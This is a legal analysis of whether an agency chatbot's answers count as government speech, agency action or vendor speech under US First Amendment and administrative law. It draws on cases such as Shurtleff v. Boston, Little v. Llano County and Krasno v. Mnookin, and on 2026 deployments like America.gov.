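# Whose speech is a government chatbot's answer: the agency's, the vendor's, or an official act?

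## How an agency chatbot is built, and the three legal answers

An agency chatbot is a language model that a public body offers to the public or its own staff, under its own name or on its own website. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and writes replies to what users type. Public bodies usually buy access from a private company, the vendor, which may have trained the model itself or may resell another company's. So when a resident asks a question on a benefits office's website, the office, the vendor and sometimes another company have all influenced the wording of the answer.

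US law has three ways to classify that paragraph. It may be government speech, which is the government's own expression and which the First Amendment does not require to be neutral between opinions. It may be agency action, meaning an official act, such as a rule, order or grant of relief, that administrative law governs. Or it may be the vendor's speech, which the Constitution protects against the government. The classification affects who may decide how the chatbot handles a contested question and what a person can do about a wrong or slanted answer.

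### From the typed message to the answer

In a hypothetical case, a state's human services department puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about food assistance. The department bought the service from a reseller, and the underlying model comes from a large AI developer. The state requires some adults to work or train to keep their benefits. The chatbot receives four messages. One resident asks, "What is the income limit?" Another asks, "Is the work requirement a good policy?" A third asks the chatbot to write to their legislator opposing the requirement. The fourth message is an angry political one about the governor, and a filter blocks it before the model writes anything.

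In a typical design, software first screens the question about the income limit for forbidden content. It searches the department's documents for passages about income limits and attaches them to the message. It also adds the system prompt, a set of standing written instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The model then writes its answer a fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each fragment, so the same question can produce different answers. Another filter may check the answer before the resident sees it.

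The developer's training has the deepest influence on the chatbot's answers. The developer chooses the text the model learns from, then adjusts the model by rewarding some replies over others. At a September 2026 panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said this stage settles, for example, whether the model has a sense of humor and how strongly it pushes back when a user seems to be wrong. The department in the example had no part in this training. If it dislikes the result, it can add instructions or buy a different model.

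Filters and system prompts come next, and more than one company may have written them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a federal procurement memo from December 2025, lists what federal agencies may ask vendors to disclose. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. The list includes training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, and the kinds of output that filters restrict. If the vendor did not develop the model, an agency can also ask what prompts, filters or further training the vendor added. It can also ask for tools to write its own instructions, which supplement the base model's system prompt.

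A department that writes "treat the work requirement neutrally" is adding a line to existing instructions that it may never have seen. Vought also warned that an agency buying through a reseller may get less information, because disclosure then depends on how far the developer will cooperate through the reseller. The memo covers only federal agencies, not the state's department, but the department is buying the same kind of software through the same kind of supply chain.

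The agency itself supplies the documents that the model retrieves, a contribution that is probably underrated. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and journalist Gounder (2026) noted that the federal government's new public chatbot is billed as answering only from official sources, and that its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary. Whoever edits those agencies' pages can change the answers without touching the model, the prompt or a filter.

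The user's message comes last, and its wording can affect the response. Reporters who put the same question to America.gov in slightly different forms got different treatment.

The value specification is all the written requirements (contract terms, system prompt, filters, test criteria) that determine how the chatbot treats contested questions. It excludes the developer's training of the model, except where the contract sets conditions on the model's behavior.

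### Deployments in 2026

America.gov shows how hard it is to tell these layers apart from the outside. The White House launched it on September 29, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, runs the site and that the White House's National Design Studio built it. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites.

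On launch day, the Associated Press asked the America.gov chatbot about the 2020 election, and it replied that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026, *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements*). While President Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to respond to the same question by refusing to answer "political questions". Legum (2026) reported in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that it gave official data on grocery prices in the morning, refused in the afternoon, and was taking such questions again by evening. The next morning at about 9:15, it refused to tell Lotz (2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*) who had won, while it told her colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. By the time her article appeared, she was getting answers too.

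It is not known whether an official changed the system prompt, and GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails. Legum wrote as though the administration had stepped in, which is a natural guess given the timing. Refusals that recite a rule against "political commentary" also look more like the result of an instruction or filter than of chance. But David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz more mundane explanations. A model can randomly answer or refuse a question that is close to what it treats as too political, and Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently. The site may also reuse stored answers, for up to two hours by its own account. The cause matters legally because a refusal that an official ordered is plainly the government's doing, while one that came from a vendor's default settings is much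 harder to attribute.

In early February 2026, RealFood.gov, the site for the new federal dietary guidelines, sent visitors to a vendor's website. The invitation read "Use Grok to get real answers about real food" and linked to grok.com, where anyone can use Elon Musk's general-purpose chatbot. After reporters sent questions on February 9, "Grok" was changed to "AI" but the link still led to grok.com, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). Visitors could ask a few questions before they were prompted to sign up.

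The Departments of Agriculture (USDA) and of Health and Human Services (HHS) linked to Grok from *America's New Dietary Guidelines*, a site whose banner identifies it as an official website of the United States government. A senior Food and Drug Administration official promoted the tool to parents and consumers, according to STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool*. But a White House official told Nextgov/FCW that the tool was simply the publicly available version of Grok and that people could use any model they liked. The departments would not tell Nextgov/FCW whether the link involved a government contract or what guardrails applied. Mullin (2026), in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, reported that some of Grok's answers contradicted the guidelines they were supposed to explain. On these facts, the recommendation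 to use Grok is the government's speech, but Grok's answers probably are not. A parent who clicked a button on a .gov page could still reasonably think they were.

Staff use is a different case. Nextgov/FCW also found that HHS was using Grok to help manage social media posts and prepare briefings, and that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was testing it as a general assistant. When an employee checks a draft and posts it on the department's account, the model works something like a word processor, and few people would call the post the vendor's. Here too, an agency may not buy directly from the developer, since a reseller, Carahsoft, offers Grok on the federal purchasing schedule.

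### The three classifications

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make a law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply that limit to every level of government but not to private companies. *State action* is conduct that the law attributes to government at any level, and without it a free-speech claim fails. A *viewpoint* is a position on a subject. A chatbot that refuses to discuss politics restricts a subject, whereas one that helps only supporters of the work requirement discriminates by viewpoint. A *forum* is a place or channel that government opens to private speech, such as the public comment period at a school board meeting. Officials may often limit a forum to certain subjects, but they may not favor a side.

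If a chatbot's answer is government speech, the agency may take a position in it. A health agency can urge people to stop smoking without also presenting the tobacco industry's side, and by the same reasoning a benefits agency could have its chatbot defend the work requirement. Courts decide whether expression is the government's by looking at factors such as who controls the message. A resident who merely disagrees has no free-speech claim, and her remedy is to vote or complain. Other law still applies, so an agency whose chatbot promoted a religion or treated people worse because of their race would violate the Constitution.

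If the answer is agency action, the legal questions are what the department did to someone and whether it had the authority and the reasons to do it. The federal Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, so a challenge to the state's benefits chatbot would rest on the state's equivalent law. Under the federal act, a court generally waits until the action is final, which roughly means that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. Most chatbot answers seem far from meeting that test at present, but the gap may narrow when chatbots begin to carry out transactions. The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete applications and renewals, so an error could disrupt someone's enrollment rather than only misinform them about it.

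If a chatbot's answer is the vendor's speech, the company's choices about what its model will and won't produce are expression that the government may not suppress or dictate. The agency, as a customer, can decline to buy the model. It is harder to say what the agency may demand as a condition of buying, or whether the company keeps its free-speech rights when the agency is paying it to answer the public. A user who claimed harm would bring the claim against the vendor under ordinary liability law, and the vendor might raise the First Amendment in its defense.

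| If the answer is... | Setting the values | Who may sue | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government speech | The agency may take a side, within other constitutional and statutory limits | Someone with a claim under one of those other limits; disagreement is not enough | Politics in most cases; a court order against a breach of the other limit |
| Agency action | The agency must stay within its statute and give adequate reasons | A person whom the action harms, usually once it is final | A court sets the action aside and the agency decides again; seldom money |
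| The vendor's speech | The vendor chooses; the agency can buy another product or negotiate terms | The vendor, against government coercion; a harmed user, against the vendor | An order stopping the coercion; damages from the vendor if liability law reaches the output |

### One answer, two questions

Of the classifications in the table, only government speech and vendor's speech compete, because both answer the First Amendment question of whose expression the chatbot's answer is. Agency action answers a separate question of administrative law, whether the agency did something that a court may review. The same communication can be both government speech and agency action. An ordinary letter denying benefits, for example, is the government speaking and also an official order that the recipient can appeal.

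Even the First Amendment question can get different answers at different layers. Barthold thinks a company makes many expressive choices in designing a model. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not. Even if Barthold is right that the developer's training is protected expression, the sentence on the department's website, written to the department's instructions and from its documents, could still count as the department's own.

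"What is the income limit?" calls for a statement of the department's rules in the department's name, so the answer is naturally read as government speech. Of the four messages, this is also the one where administrative law matters most, because a family that gets the wrong figure may never apply. Administrative law matters much less for "Is the work requirement a good policy?" The reply changes nobody's entitlement, so a reviewing court would have little to set aside. The argument is about whether the department may use its chatbot to take a side, or whether the opinion really came from the developer's training.

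The request "Write to my legislator opposing it" fits none of the classifications well. The letter would carry the resident's name and opinion, so calling it government speech seems strained. If the chatbot writes letters in favor of the work requirement but declines to write letters against it, the department starts to look like it is running a forum that admits only one side. The blocked message is even further from government speech, because the resident wrote the words and others only blocked them. State action is easy to find if the department chose the filter's rule. It is more debatable if the reseller switched the filter on by default and nobody at the department knew, though the department will struggle to disown what happens in a channel it runs.

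When America.gov opened at the end of September 2026, apparently no US ruling had classified an agency chatbot's output under any of these headings. Press reports from the launch mention none, but that is thin evidence, since a trial court or a state benefits tribunal could have ruled without press coverage, and the reports don't cover later decisions. The nearest decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a private company's product, in which a federal trial court declined in 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that a model's output is speech. The case later settled.

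Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that looking for a human speaker behind the output is a distraction, because the First Amendment protects communication, including the listener's right to receive it, and courts have never required human authorship. That may well be right when a legislature tries to restrict a private chatbot, since the government is then interfering in a conversation it is not part of. It does not help much with the benefits chatbot, where the government is already a party to the conversation and whether it may slant the reply depends on whether the reply is its own speech.

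## Deciding whether the agency is the speaker

Government speech is easiest to recognize when an official picks the words. According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but does not change the legal definition. A citizen who thinks the term misleading has no free-speech claim against an agency that uses it, because the government is choosing its own words without restricting hers.

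No official chooses the words of a chatbot's reply. Someone at the human services department approved the purchase and someone wrote a few instructions, but the model generates each reply when a resident asks a question. To decide whether that reply is the department's own speech, a court would draw on cases about advertisements, monuments, license plates, trademarks and flags. In all of them, private people supplied money, words or images, and the judges had to decide whether the result was government speech.

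Whether the government is the speaker usually decides a free-speech case, because the rule against viewpoint discrimination does not bind a government that speaks for itself (Schiller, 2025, *Covert Coercion*).

### From beef advertisements to flagpoles

An agency with a chatbot would probably cite *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) first. Federal law required cattle producers to pay toward advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner", and some objected to funding a message they disagreed with. The Supreme Court held that the advertisements were the government's own speech, even though a beef industry committee worked out the details. Congress and the Secretary of Agriculture had set the overall message, and the Secretary had final approval over every word.

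*Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) concerned a Utah city that had accepted a donated Ten Commandments monument for its park but rejected a monument of the Seven Aphorisms from Summum, a religious group. The Court held that the city spoke by selecting which permanent monuments to display, even if private donors had made and paid for them. It added that a city does not necessarily endorse the meaning a donor sees in a monument. The Court also considered space, since a park can accommodate many speakers in turn but only a few monuments. It thought it absurd that accepting the Statue of Liberty might have obliged the country to find a comparable place for a "Statue of Autocracy".

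*Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015) extended the doctrine to license plates. Texas let private groups propose designs but rejected one with the Confederate battle flag. The majority relied on the state's name on every plate, the public's association of plates with the state, and the state's active review of designs, more than a dozen of which it had rejected. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. According to PolicyRisk's legal explainer *Government Speech Doctrine*, he worried that if official approval turns private speech into government speech, people who use government property to speak could lose their protection.

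The Court limited what counts as government speech in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). The Patent and Trademark Office had refused to register the name of a rock band, The Slants, because it considered the name disparaging, and it argued that registered trademarks were government speech. The Court rejected this argument. The office doesn't consider whether the government agrees with a mark, it must register any mark that meets the statutory conditions, and few people know what registration means. The Court added that if the millions of registered marks, many of which contradict each other, were government speech, the government would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently".

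The current method for deciding whether the government is speaking comes from a dispute over a flagpole outside Boston's City Hall. The city usually flew its own flag from the pole but let groups raise theirs during ceremonies on the plaza. Between 2005 and 2017 it approved 284 ceremonies, with about 50 different flags, and refused none. Then Harold Shurtleff, the director of a group called Camp Constitution, asked to raise what he called the Christian flag. A city official refused, fearing that this would violate the constitutional ban on establishing a religion.

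In the Supreme Court's *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the majority considered three kinds of evidence: the history of the expression, who the public would probably think was speaking, and how much the government had actively shaped or controlled the message. The history favored Boston, since flags at a seat of government have long carried official messages. The evidence of public perception was inconclusive. As *First Amendment Leading Case* (2022) explains, a passerby might see three flags as one official display, or might notice private citizens holding a ceremony with no city official in sight.

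The Court decided the case on how much Boston had controlled the flags' messages. Boston managed dates and crowds, but its application form asked only for contact details and a short description of the event. The employee who handled applications never asked to see a flag, and no written policy said which flags groups could fly. So the flags were private speech, and Boston had discriminated by viewpoint when it refused to fly one.

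Alito agreed with the result but not the method. He objected that control is also an essential part of censorship, so extensive government control does not show who is speaking. He would find government speech only where a government deliberately conveys "a message of its own through persons authorized to speak on its behalf" (quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Shurtleff v. Boston*) and does not abridge private speech in doing so. The authority requirement resembles the one in *Lindke v. Freed* (2024) for officials' social media posts. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, notes that on Alito's view the government can speak through private parties by making them its agents or by adopting their medium, as when a city takes ownership of a monument.

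Only Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined him, so the three-factor inquiry is the law. His test is still a useful second check because anyone applying it has to name an official and a message.

### Choosing the expression to classify

Before applying any of these tests, a court must identify the expression it is classifying. Disputes over library books show how much depends on that choice. Libraries are also the closest analogy in the case law to a language model, because a public body selects a large collection of other people's words and offers it to the public.

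The most quoted decision is *Little v. Llano County* (2025), which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard as a full court. Officials in a rural Texas county had removed 17 books from the public library after complaints. Some dealt with sex, gender or the history of racism, and seven were children's books such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. Seven patrons sued. Judge Kyle Duncan's opinion rejected their claim on two grounds, only one of which had majority support.

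Ten of the 17 judges in *Little v. Llano County* agreed that patrons cannot use a "right to receive information" to challenge which books a library buys, keeps or removes. Only seven joined the part that says a library's collection decisions are government speech, so a lawyer who cites *Little* for that point is citing a minority of the court. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, which left the judgment in place without endorsing either ground.

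The seven judges' reasoning is still useful. They held that whoever selects and presents a collection expresses something by doing so, and they relied on *Summum* and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media platforms. On this view, the library's message is only that these books are worth reading, so it isn't speaking as Captain Ahab when it offers *Moby-Dick* or recommending Nazism when it owns *Mein Kampf*.

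The Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa and six other states, had taken a different view of the same activity. Iowa had ordered schools to remove books that describe sex acts, and the state defended the law as government speech. In *GLBT Youth in IA Schools, etc. v. Kimberly Reynolds* (2024), which also covered the publishers' suit, *Penguin Random House v. Robbins*, the judges doubted that the public would see it that way. They wrote that a good school library might hold Plato, Marx, Hitler and Tocqueville, and that a state saying all of that would be babbling, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *8th Circuit Says Iowa Can Keep Its LGBTQ-Targeting Book Ban*. Duncan replied that they had mistaken the words in the books for the act of choosing them. He seems right on that narrow point, although the Eighth Circuit judges could answer that the public may not notice an act of choosing when the books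 on the shelf are so varied.

When the publishers' case returned to the Eighth Circuit, they lost, but the court did not rule that the library was government speech. *Penguin Random House v. Robbins* (2026) put school libraries in a middle category, "school-sponsored" speech, which covers activities that people might reasonably think carry the school's approval. A school may edit such speech for reasons reasonably related to teaching, and the judges thought a ban on descriptions of sex acts met that standard. The court later refused to rehear the case, and on July 27, 2026, Penguin Random House and its partners filed an amended complaint about nine particular books, including *1984*.

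The middle category applies to schools, so it doesn't carry over to a benefits office. But if neither of the usual labels seemed to fit well, a judge might take a similar approach and let the agency edit the chatbot's answers as long as it gave a reason related to the service.

A federal trial court in Florida has rejected the government-speech argument for school libraries, and the state has appealed. When two judges pressed Florida on the theory's limits at argument in April 2026, it accepted that it could lawfully stock only Republican authors, only anti-oil literature or only pamphlets for one candidate, as Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026) reports. By the same logic, the human services department could fill its chatbot's document store only with praise for the work requirement.

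The distinction between choosing a work and saying what is in it applies to several parts of a chatbot service. The seven judges in *Little* cited a 2009 ruling of another appeals court, *Sutliffe v. Epping School District*, which held that a town speaks by deciding which links to put on its website. That supports treating the RealFood.gov link to Grok as the government's own speech. Buying a model and loading documents for it to search are choices of the same kind. But even the opinion most favorable to government treats the words in the books as their authors' speech, so an agency cannot use *Little* to argue that choosing a model makes every sentence it writes the agency's own.

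In another respect, the library comparison understates the agency's part. Library readers know that a novel is its author's work. A resident who uses the benefits chatbot sees a reply under the department's name, with no other author named, and the reply did not exist until she asked for it. That is closer to commissioning an advertisement than to shelving a novel, so *Johanns* is probably the better precedent for the words of a reply. The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Chiras v. Miller* (2005) supports this, holding that when Texas selects a textbook to teach the state curriculum, the speaker is the state, not the textbook's author.

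For a resident who dislikes a chatbot's slanted answer, the part of *Little* that won a majority may matter more than whether the agency is the speaker. Her complaint is that the government should have given her different information, and ten judges held that the First Amendment contains no right to demand that of a library. The holding concerns books, and a court could confine it to them. If it extends to chatbots, her free-speech claim fails in Texas whoever the speaker is.

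### History, perception and control, layer by layer

If the court does reach that point in the benefits case, the evidence it considers will differ a good deal between layers of the chatbot.

| Layer | History | Public perception | The department's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's training | None as a government activity | Residents cannot see it | None beyond the choice of product |
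| The vendor's filters and prompts | Thin; contractors who answer an agency's phones come closest | Residents see only the refusals | Real if the contract lets the department read and change them |
| The department's instructions | Long; agencies have always given staff scripts | Hidden, though the reply appears in the department's name | Complete over the wording, partial over the effect |
| The department's documents | Long; leaflets, notices and web pages | Often visible as links or citations | Complete |
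| The resident's own message | People have always written to agencies | Plainly the resident's | None |

The answer to "What is the income limit?" draws mostly on the department's documents, and all three factors favor government speech. Benefits offices published income limits long before they had websites, the resident takes the figure as the department's, and if the department changes the figure in its documents, the answer should change too. The model produces the wording, much as the industry committee did in *Johanns*. Alito's test probably gives the same result, because officials with authority over the program set the limit and meant the public to know it.

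"Is the work requirement a good policy?" is harder, and each of the factors needs more care.

A court can make the history look strong or weak by describing it broadly or narrowly. Governments have long defended their policies in speeches, pamphlets and posters, but they have much less of a tradition of privately answering one resident's request for an opinion at a benefits counter. Judges in the library cases split over the same choice. The Eighth Circuit looked for a history of the state controlling the *removal* of books, while the seven judges in *Little* looked for a history of shaping collections in general and found one going back to the 1830s.

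Judges tend to decide whom the public takes to be speaking by imagining how someone would react. In *Little*, Duncan imagined a patron who learns that the library stocks no Stephen King because the staff consider his books trash. The patron would complain to the library board, not to King, so Duncan concluded that the public must know who is speaking. A resident who got a slanted answer about the work requirement would likewise complain to the department, not to an AI developer she may never have heard of. But complaints show whom people hold responsible, which is not quite the same as whom they take to be speaking. A Bostonian who disliked a flag on City Hall Plaza would presumably have complained to City Hall, even though the flag was private speech.

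Press coverage of America.gov is some evidence of how outsiders talk about the chatbot, though reporters are not typical users. News outlets called it "Trump's chatbot" in headlines about it contradicting him, which fits the idea of a government product better than that of a government spokesman. A survey would be better evidence than headlines or hypotheticals. Researchers could show people an exchange on the department's actual page and ask whether the department, a company or nobody in particular was giving an opinion. The department, or someone suing it, should consider commissioning a survey before trial.

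A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may do less than agencies hope, because it concerns accuracy and names no other speaker. Llano County had a written policy disclaiming endorsement of any author's views. The seven judges gave that policy no weight because it concerned what the books said, and the library expressed its message by choosing them.

The remaining factor is control, which counted most in *Shurtleff*. If the department has given no instruction about the work requirement and loaded no document that defends it, any opinion in the reply comes from the developer's training. The department is then in the same position as Boston, which owned the flagpole but never asked to see the flag. If the department instead wrote "explain the department's reasons for the requirement" and supplied a policy paper, the reply starts to look like the beef campaign.

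An instruction to "treat the requirement neutrally" falls between the two. The department has decided how the reply should sound, but nobody there chose the arguments for and against the requirement. The department's decision not to take a side is its own speech in roughly the way a library's choice of books is.

The same chatbot can therefore give one answer that is clearly the department's speech and another that may not be. When the Supreme Court considered Boston's third flagpole, it accepted that flags on the plaza usually convey the city's message, then asked whether that was still so on the 20 or so days a year when private groups raised theirs. A court can likewise consider a chatbot's replies subject by subject. The Court also left Boston free to change its policy, and an agency can improve its position by deciding in advance what it wants to say on a subject.

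### Answers that no official read

A resident's lawyer would stress most that nobody at the department read the reply before it went out. The Secretary of Agriculture could approve every word of the beef advertisements. Texas reviewed each plate design, and Pleasant Grove's officials knew what the monuments in their park looked like. Boston lost largely because its employee never looked at the flags. A live chatbot cannot work if someone has to approve each answer, so on a strict reading of these cases, its answers can never be government speech.

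The department would reply that it only has to control the general message. On this reading, *Johanns* lets officials set the theme and leave the details to others, and the department has done that by choosing the chatbot's subject, documents and instructions. It might add that employees who speak as part of their official duties speak for the government, a rule Schiller takes from *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), even though no supervisor reads in advance what a telephone agent will tell a caller. The telephone comparison makes the strict reading hard to accept.

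In *Johanns*, however, the government had set the overall message *and* approved every word, and the Court relied on both facts. An agency that has only set the overall message is asking a court to extend the case. The extension seems modest when the chatbot restates a rule or gives reasons that the department wrote down, but it is much larger when a resident asks something no official had considered. If she moves on from the work requirement to the minimum wage and the chatbot offers a view, that view doesn't fill in the details of any message the agency set.

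Testing might fill part of the gap. Suppose that before launch the department asked the chatbot the work-requirement question several hundred times, in different words, read the replies, and changed the instructions until it was satisfied. The department would then have reviewed a sample of the speech and rejected some of it, which puts it closer to Texas with its license plates than to Boston. No court seems to have accepted sampling as approval, but it is the most practical evidence of control a department could produce.

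Language models sometimes state things that appear in none of their sources, so the benefits chatbot might give an income limit that the department never set. The history and perception factors still point to the department as the speaker, and the error is harmful because people take the figure to be the department's. The control factor points the other way, since nobody at the department chose the figure. Alito's test could be read either way: the department meant to tell people about income limits, but it did not mean to give them this one. The comparison with staff favors attributing the answer to the department, because a press officer who misreads a number has still spoken for the agency.

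Little in free-speech law depends on whether the agency is the speaker. Government speech is a defense against the charge that the government discriminated among private speakers, such as the band that wanted to register its name in *Matal* and the group that wanted to raise a flag in *Shurtleff*. When a chatbot states a false income limit, it does not displace anyone else's message, and a family that relied on the figure wants benefits or compensation, which other bodies of law govern. An answer that fails the government-speech test also does not automatically become the vendor's speech, because a court could decide that an invented figure expresses nobody's view.

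Contradictory answers are a more serious problem for the agency. If America.gov's conflicting replies to two reporters about the 2020 election were both government speech, *Matal*'s joke about the government babbling is close to a literal description. Challengers in Florida make a similar point about school libraries. One of them asked in Publishers Weekly's *Tango Plaintiffs Plan an Appeal to the 11th Circuit* why elementary schools don't all have the same books if the government is choosing them.

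But inconsistent answers alone shouldn't decide whether the agency is the speaker. Two caseworkers can give contradictory advice, and both speak for the agency. In *Matal* the contradictions mattered because the trademark office was not allowed to choose between marks based on their message. So a court would want to know why the chatbot's answers vary. A benefits chatbot that explains the same income limit in ten different ways is still conveying one message. But if it praises the work requirement on Monday and condemns it on Tuesday, the department had no position for either reply to express.

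The department may wait until someone sues to decide its position, and then call whichever answers it prefers its own speech. Boston did something similar with its flag program. Only after it wanted to keep a flag out did the city claim that the program expressed a message. Users can also steer a chatbot's answers. If a resident gets it to repeat a slogan she typed, the slogan is still her speech, even though it appears on the department's website.

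Alito's test is strictest about who decided the message. A model is not a person authorized to speak for anyone, so the authority has to come from an official who settled the message and used the software to deliver it. The vendor could count as the department's agent, but only for messages the department asked it to carry. If a junior web manager added "defend the work requirement" to the system prompt on his own initiative, the department would look like a speaker with firm control of its message under the *Shurtleff* factors. But the reply would not be government speech under Alito's test unless the manager had the power to state the department's position, or someone with that power later adopted it.

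The web manager's line also exposes a weakness in the three factors. Schiller observes that voters can punish officials for what they say, but that this political check fails when people do not know the government is speaking. Residents who use the chatbot see the department's name but not the instruction, so they may take a commissioned argument for a computer's impartial summary. The name supports the department's legal claim to be the speaker on perception, and the hidden instruction supports it on control, so the claim can be strong even when voters don't know the department has taken a side. Publishing the system prompt would fix that with almost no effort.

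## Finding where viewpoint neutrality and other limits still bind the agency

No theory of government speech covers the messages residents type to the benefits chatbot, and no court appears to have ruled on such messages. The closest cases concern comments on official web pages, and the officials lost in three recent federal appeals.

### Filters that block a critic's message

Madeline Krasno looked after primates in a University of Wisconsin–Madison laboratory when she was a student. In 2020 she began posting comments against animal research under the university's Instagram and Facebook posts. The university said her comments were off topic. It hid them, restricted her Instagram account for about four months and ran filters that hid any comment containing words such as "lab", "monkeys" or "cruelty".

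Judge Pryor (2025) wrote the opinion in *Madeline Krasno v. Jennifer Mnookin* for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. Applying *Shurtleff*, she first found that the comments were private speech, because they appeared under each commenter's username without anyone at the university choosing them. The filters did not change that, because they only removed comments containing certain words, and Krasno got past them by putting spaces between letters.

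When a government restricts private speech on property it controls, the rules depend on the type of forum. Streets and parks are *traditional public forums*. A *designated public forum* is another place the government has deliberately opened to speech in general. In both, a restriction based on content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. A *limited public forum* is open only to certain speakers or subjects, and a *nonpublic forum*, such as an ordinary government office, is not open for public speech. In these last two, a restriction must be neutral between viewpoints and reasonable given what the place is for.

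Courts classify a forum by the government's intent, which they infer from its stated purpose and practice. They have usually treated official pages with no rules for comments as designated forums, and pages with published rules as limited ones. A benefits chatbot looks like a limited forum at most. The department opened it for questions about benefits and can probably restrict it to that subject.

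But a subject limit has to be workable. In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak*, Judge Garcia (2024) explained why a comment filter at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was unworkable. NIH enforced its rule against off-topic comments by hiding any comment with words such as "animal", "testing" or "cruel". On a post showing the eye of an anesthetized zebrafish, the filter would have hidden the comment "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel", which NIH's lawyers admitted was on topic.

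NIH had never defined "off-topic", even for its own moderators. The filter ignored the post and the rest of the comment. People whose comments it hid typically received no notice and had little way to get them restored. Garcia contrasted this with the public library internet filters that the Supreme Court upheld in 2003, where a patron could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

Suppose the angry message to the benefits chatbot reads, "The governor is a liar and my kids are hungry. When will you decide my application?" A filter that reacts to the word "liar" blocks an ordinary service question along with the insult. This is the same problem as in the zebrafish example, and it is worse if the resident sees only an error message. The department would be in a much better position if it wrote down what the filter is for, told residents when it had blocked something, and gave them a way to reach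 a person.

A filter's word list can also discriminate by viewpoint. Pryor found that the university's list did, because opponents of animal testing would be likely to use many of the words on it. Garcia noticed a similar skew at NIH but did not rule on it separately. A benefits filter that catches "cruel" and "heartless" but lets "fair" and "generous" through has the same defect.

A rule against disrespect is no safer. In 2022, the chairman of Cedar Lake, a small Wisconsin town, posted a notice on the town's website calling for more regulation of recreational vehicles. Of the fifteen comments that addressed the substance, thirteen disagreed. The chairman called critics disrespectful, told them they could no longer comment and deleted their comments. In *Elizabeth Schulte v. Kenneth Leners*, Judge Easterbrook (2026) held that no reasonable official could have thought this lawful, since the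 government may not exclude a viewpoint from a public forum even if the speech is offensive. The chairman therefore could not use qualified immunity, a defense that protects officials from damages when the law was unclear. An official who blocked chatbot messages would have a better claim to that defense, because the existing cases concern comments that other people can read.

Officials also cannot silence a speaker because listeners object. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit recognized that this kind of "heckler's veto" can occur even in a limited forum, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Boddy v. Grech* (2026).

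Easterbrook had dissented in *Krasno* a year before he wrote *Schulte*. He compared the university's Facebook page to its alumni magazine, whose editor may reject any letter. He argued that if the university has rules about what appears on the page, it is curating its own publication. Cedar Lake had no rules, so he could decide for the commenter without contradicting his dissent. The argument is serious when applied to comment sections, but it does little to help the benefits department, which does not display residents' messages and so has no publication to curate.

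The same fact weakens the resident's forum claim, though. Communications of the ACM's *Public Business and Private Accounts* explains that blocking someone on social media raises a First Amendment problem because it stops her from speaking to other users. A right to speak to the government does not oblige the government to listen, which is why some courts have let officials mute people whom they may not block. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* similarly says that private chatbots respond to individuals and should not count as "modern public squares". In a private chat with the department, there are no other users for the resident to reach. If the filter drops a message that only abuses the governor, the department can plausibly say that it has declined to listen.

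The resident has a better claim if the department withholds a service because of what she said. The Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials’ Use of Social Media* (2024) notes that retaliation for the content or viewpoint of speech can violate the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, she doesn't have to show that a forum exists. She has to show that her speech was protected, that the department did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that it did so because of her speech. If the software ends her access after three messages criticizing the governor, she can no longer check which documents she needs for her renewal, and that is a loss whether or not anyone else could read the messages.

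Forum analysis would fit much better if the department used the chatbot to collect public comments on a proposed rule and then published them. The residents would have an audience again, and a filter that removed critics' comments would distort the debate.

A chatbot does not suppress any speech when it declines to give an opinion on a question such as "Is the work requirement a good policy?"

### Who did the blocking

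The resident also has to show state action. The leading case on official accounts is *Lindke v. Freed* (2024). James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, had a public Facebook page where he posted mostly about his family but sometimes about city business. Kevin Lindke commented on the page to criticize the city's handling of the pandemic, and Freed deleted his comments and blocked him.

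The Supreme Court held unanimously that an official's social media activity is state action only if he "possessed actual authority to speak on the State's behalf" and purported to use that authority in the posts at issue. That authority can come from written law or settled custom, but an official appearance alone does not establish it. The Court did not decide whether Freed, the official in the case, met this test or what an official who meets it may delete.

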